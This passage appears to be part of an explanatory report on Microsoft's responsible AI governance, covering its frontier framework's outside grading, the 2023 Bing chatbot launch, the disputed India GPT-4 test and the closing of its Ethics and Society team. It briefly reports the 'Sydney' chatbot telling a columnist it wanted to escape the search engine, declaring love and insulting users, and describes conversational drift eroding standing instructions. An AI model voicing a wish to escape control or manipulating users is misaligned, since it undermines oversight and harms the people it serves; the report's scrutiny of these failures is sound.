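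Microsoft's main outside evidence is its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Microsoft says it is one of the few companies certified across a broad range of products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot. Certification means an auditor has found a working system of policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. It does not show that a particular product is safe or that every team met every requirement.

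The company also reports nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten per working day. About 30% involved agents. Microsoft describes the total inconsistently, in one passage as reviews it conducted and in another as cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. As with sensitive uses, it does not say how many releases the reviewers changed or stopped.

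Some products get closer scrutiny. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The company also worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe dangers such as biological weapons. These numbers are small compared with 2,500 releases, so most releases probably rely mainly on the product teams' own testing.

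### An outside grade for the frontier framework

The most detailed independent assessment covers only Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, released *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed all of them.

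Microsoft scored 18% overall, level with Amazon in joint sixth place. The four areas count equally toward the total.

| Area | Microsoft | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 41% |
| Governing risks | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% |

Microsoft did best on organization and security. It had the highest score for describing its governance structure (90%) and for internal audit (50%), and the researchers praised its protection for employees who report concerns. But they found no sign of risk modeling (working out step by step how a model could lead to harm) and no explanation of why Microsoft had chosen its three dangers. They criticized the thin description of safeguards against misuse, the vague conditions for a pause, and the lack of a process for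 showing that a model would not escape human control.

The scores were low partly because the researchers deliberately used an ambitious benchmark. Even a framework that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored only 54%. The researchers graded only the text, so a company could score badly despite good practices if its document was brief, or score well while breaking detailed promises. The study therefore does not show whether Microsoft follows its framework, and it did not examine the Responsible AI Standard.

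Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026, after the researchers had graded the first version. It responded most directly to the criticism about risk modeling. Microsoft now describes risk models that cover specific scenarios, attackers, technical obstacles, and the likelihood and severity of harm, but it does not publish them. It also lists ways of finding new risks, such as open-ended red teaming and incident monitoring. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, and a change log briefly explains several of the revisions.

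Other criticisms still apply. Microsoft sets no risk thresholds for the two new dangers and says it is still researching how to test for them. It gives examples of safeguards against misuse but does not specify which ones each risk level requires. Its promise to pause still depends on what it considers sufficient mitigation. Microsoft also now promises to review the framework only every twelve months, down from the six-month reviews for which Stelling and colleagues gave it credit.

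The 2026 report shows some improvement in outside involvement, where the framework had scored poorly. Besides hiring outside firms, Microsoft has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute that let qualified outsiders test its models. None of the twelve frameworks in the study included a promise to let such evaluators report their findings without interference, and Microsoft's revised version doesn't include one either.

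Microsoft also writes that the February changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, the company was probably already modeling risks when it received its 7% score, which partly reflects what it had left out of the document. The revision would then have improved the public description more than the practice.

The framework's wording may soon matter more. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law lets the state fine large frontier developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Microsoft has aligned its framework's scope with this law and with similar rules in New York and the European Union.

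## The release of GPT-4 in Bing and the closing of the Ethics and Society team

In the summer of 2022 Microsoft began testing a new language model from OpenAI, an AI company in which it had invested billions of dollars. In February 2023 it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. This period was the hardest known test of the structure that Crampton had described in 2021. Bing was a product for the general public and used technology that was new even to Microsoft's specialists, while the police request for facial recognition had involved one customer and a familiar technology. Microsoft also badly wanted to take search traffic from Google.

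### Testing before the launch

Brad Smith described the early testing in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), a Microsoft blog post published on 2 February, five days before the launch. He wrote that a small group of senior leaders and responsible AI experts began using the technology early in the summer, and that advances Microsoft had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023. A team from several disciplines then worked with OpenAI to test how the model behaved without added safeguards, and found that it could repeat stereotypes and state falsehoods convincingly.

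Crampton gave a similar account to the magazine Technology Record. According to Chambers, she said that Microsoft built new tests for harms that might arise when the model answered questions in a search engine. By November 2022 staff had worked out how to measure "hallucination", the model's tendency to make up facts. Their main remedy was to base its answers on search results. Bing finds high-ranking web pages, the model writes its reply from them, and the user gets links to check.

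The Aether Committee also examined GPT-4 before its release, in what it calls a Laser study. In these studies, experts from different teams spend weeks or months on one potentially disruptive technology and report to senior leadership. They examine a model's capabilities and potentially harmful behaviors, and recommend further research and safeguards. According to Horvitz's page *Aether Committee*, the GPT-4 study gave the product teams guidance months before the model became generally available. An earlier study covered GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant.

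The page does not give the study's findings or identify which recommendations the Bing team accepted. In an April 2023 document on the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) lists Aether and the Office of Responsible AI among the groups that worked on the product. The advisers therefore had access to the model early enough to influence the design, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it they changed.

### Warnings from India

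Microsoft was also testing a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, with users in India. A spokesperson told Semafor that these tests began in late 2020 with earlier models.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that by November 2022 users in India were encountering the behavior that later embarrassed Microsoft. One person wrote on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

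Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said after the launch that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Semafor's reporter thought executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but not for overlooking how often chatbots misbehave when people provoke them, a lesson Microsoft had learned from Tay in 2016. She also argued that Microsoft should have disclosed the Indian trials and what it learned from them, since transparency is one of its AI principles.

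The missed complaints point to a practical weakness in the program. Its Champs and reviewers depend on someone to recognize a problem and pass it on, and a customer complaint on a public forum had no obvious way of reaching them.

### The launch and the "Sydney" replies

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a paper Microsoft wrote for the British government that October, is the company's fullest account of its preparations. Testers had first worked with OpenAI to attack the model itself, and then attacked the finished application. Others used Bing as an ordinary person would and looked for problems that could arise without malicious intent. Microsoft also added a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions that guides the model's behavior, and filters to catch harmful text.

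Within two weeks the chatbot was on the front page of the *New York Times*. It told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married (Fortune (2023)).

Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns because of what it calls "conversational drift". A language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a conversation becomes hostile or romantic, the model has more and more such text to continue, and its standing instructions can lose some of their influence. A short limit ends the conversation before it drifts far, but makes the chatbot less useful for anything complicated. Roach reports in Digital Trends that Microsoft later relaxed the limit gradually.

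Meanwhile, Microsoft kept expanding the product. By 22 February it was bringing the chatbot to smartphones, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

Microsoft defended this approach by saying that some faults only appear in use. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, told Axios that month. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark as an example of companies testing products on the public when they should keep them in the laboratory until they are safe.

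Mehdi had a point, because a few dozen testers cannot anticipate everything that thousands of users will try, and a limited preview keeps the number of people who encounter a fault fairly small. But his argument is weaker for this fault, since users in India had already reported hostile replies and Microsoft could easily have limited the length of conversations from the first day.

OpenAI had apparently also warned Microsoft to move slowly on putting GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the warning in June 2023. Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which summarizes the *Journal*'s report.

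### The Deployment Safety Board and the disputed test

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which decided whether a new model was ready. Crampton's 2021 post does not list the board, only bodies that belong to Microsoft alone. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021 and says the two companies set them up well before any law or outside commitment required such a review.

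The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or before either company puts it into another product. Staff document in detail the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience. The board's review also covers the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviews the model inside the finished product, where engineers can add more safeguards. Microsoft says GPT-4 went through the joint process.

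In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the *New York Times*, in a story reprinted by the NZ Herald, that he had been told Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. By his account, the board found out about the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

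Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, telling the *Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft had not withdrawn the denial when the technology newsletter Platformer covered the story in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, which described the Indian test as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *Times* article.

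The *New Yorker* returned to the matter on 7 April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. They reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* gives a short summary of the investigation.

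Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 in India after the investigation was published. Accounts differ on when the company changed its position, and Madhyamam's is second-hand, but the reversal must have come after Shaw's denial in June 2024.

The confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, covers only the use of GPT-4. The claim that Microsoft lacked clearance still depends on former OpenAI employees and the *New Yorker*'s reporting. Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI advised against the test, but that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from lower-level staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly did not mention the test at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, a director, heard of it informally afterward.

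Shaw referred to a "predecessor" of the joint board, but in 2023 Microsoft had said that the board's own process was used to review GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that the companies began reviewing models together in 2021 and set up the board under its present name later. If so, the rules in force in 2022 may have been looser than those Microsoft described to the British government. It would still be a serious matter if Microsoft tested an unreleased model on the public without the joint reviewers' approval.

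It isn't clear from these accounts whether the Office of Responsible AI or Aether knew about the test, so the episode is stronger evidence about the joint board than about the bodies in Crampton's post.

### The closing of the Ethics and Society team

While Microsoft was preparing Bing, it was cutting Ethics and Society, a team within its AI organization that had helped designers put the AI principles into practice. Crampton's 2021 post does not name the team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is the main account of the layoffs.

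The Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, with about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how a product could harm people. In October 2022 a reorganization reduced the team to about seven, and most of the others moved to other parts of Microsoft. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned in a video call that Microsoft was closing the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time.

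Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the October reorganization. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He said that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the company's negative effects on society. Montgomery refused. He said that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, but Microsoft closed it five months later.

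Former members told Platformer that colleagues would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and say "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how to apply the principles, and made rules where none existed. The former members had lost their jobs or seen their team broken up, so they had reason to stress its importance. But their complaint matches what engineering teams had said in the pilot of the first Responsible AI Standard. Version 2 was more concrete, but Microsoft did not formalize its requirements for generative AI until 2023. The team therefore shrank when product groups had the least written guidance on the new models.

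In 2022, as one of its last projects, the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. A prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could harm artists financially and damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name.

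Employees said Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both statements can be true, since Microsoft could have addressed the concerns in other ways.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told Platformer that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office over the previous six years. Crampton gave a longer reply on 1 May 2023 in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. She wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to models such as GPT-4, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. She said closing the rest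 of the team affected seven people, the same number Platformer reported.

She argued that a single team could not make a whole company follow its principles, and that experts do more good inside the groups that build products. The hub-and-spoke model rests on this reasoning, and Montgomery had said much the same in October. The disadvantage is that specialists inside a product group report to managers who want the product to ship, and a separate team can more easily tell those managers to slow down.

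Crampton wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. She said the number had grown since 2017 but gave no earlier figures, so her total doesn't show whether staffing rose or fell during the rush to release OpenAI's models. She also promised that Microsoft would hire more specialists and assign more people to the work full time.

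The post also introduced the Responsible AI Council, an executive group that oversees the program and is chaired by Smith and Scott. In 2023 its members included representatives of Aether, the Office and the engineering teams, along with senior business leaders accountable for carrying out the rules. Crampton did not say when the Council began to meet, so it is unclear whether it had any part in the decision to launch Bing.

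The choice of chairs has an advantage, because few people at Microsoft have more power to make a product team comply. But Scott is also one of the two executives Montgomery named as the source of the pressure to ship.

### What became of the 2021 bodies

By 2026 the program had more layers of management than the one in Crampton's 2021 post. Microsoft describes them in its latest transparency report.

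| Function | January 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | Senior Leadership Team | Responsible AI Council, with quarterly oversight meetings |
| Company rules and case reviews | Office of Responsible AI | Office of Responsible AI |
| Expert advice | Aether Committee | Aether does not appear in the governance description |
| Engineering support | RAISE | RAISE does not appear in the governance description |
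| Work inside business groups | Champs | Corporate vice presidents, division-level leaders and champions |
| Board of directors | Not part of the hub or spokes | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee |

The Council consists of corporate vice presidents who represent all areas of the business, including engineering and sales. Division-level leaders put policy changes into practice, and the champions help product groups day to day. The program's leaders also meet regularly with the board committee. In 2021, champions relied mainly on persuasion. The newer structure places a senior executive above each group of champions, and that executive can be held responsible if the group ignores the rules.

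Aether's status is harder to establish. It was still active in the spring of 2023, when it sat on the Council, and Horvitz's undated page describes its advisory work in the present tense. The 2026 description of the Council lists only the vice presidents as members. Researchers may have lost their place there, or Microsoft may simply have given a shorter description. The omission is not enough to conclude that Aether has closed.

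Even less is known about RAISE. Microsoft's June 2023 slides, *Emerging AI Trends and Responsible AI*, list "Responsible AI in Engineering" as established in 2020, without indicating whether the group still existed. Its kind of work continued. In 2024 Crampton led the team that set the rules, and Sarah Bird, by then Chief Product Officer for Responsible AI, was in charge of implementing them, according to Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*. Bird's organization may have absorbed RAISE, but no available source confirms this.

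### Did commercial pressure override the structure?

The main evidence that it did is Microsoft's timing. The company launched Bing after complaints from India and a reported warning from OpenAI, and extended it to phones while it was still fixing the chatbot's behavior. Montgomery's recorded remarks are especially strong evidence, because he was explaining a decision to his own staff and had no reason to exaggerate the pressure. Microsoft also had a large financial incentive, telling investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

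There is also evidence that the structure worked and that Microsoft learned from the experience. Specialists tested the model for months, Aether studied it before its general release, and the company began with a limited preview that it could correct quickly. The Office survived the layoffs. Microsoft then created a process for governing generative AI releases, which it described in its 2024 report.

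Some later changes address the failures of 2022 and 2023. In 2025 Microsoft formalized incident response plans for 13 topics, which could help complaints like those from India reach someone able to act on them. The company has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, but it does not report how often employees have used the policy to raise such concerns.

The first reading better explains the release of Bing, and the second explains much of what Microsoft did afterward. The specialists clearly influenced the product's safeguards, but no public example from these months shows Aether, the Office or the joint board delaying a launch. Most of the evidence of improvement comes from Microsoft and concerns the processes it has added, so it does not settle whether reviewers could now hold back a product the chief executive wanted to release quickly.
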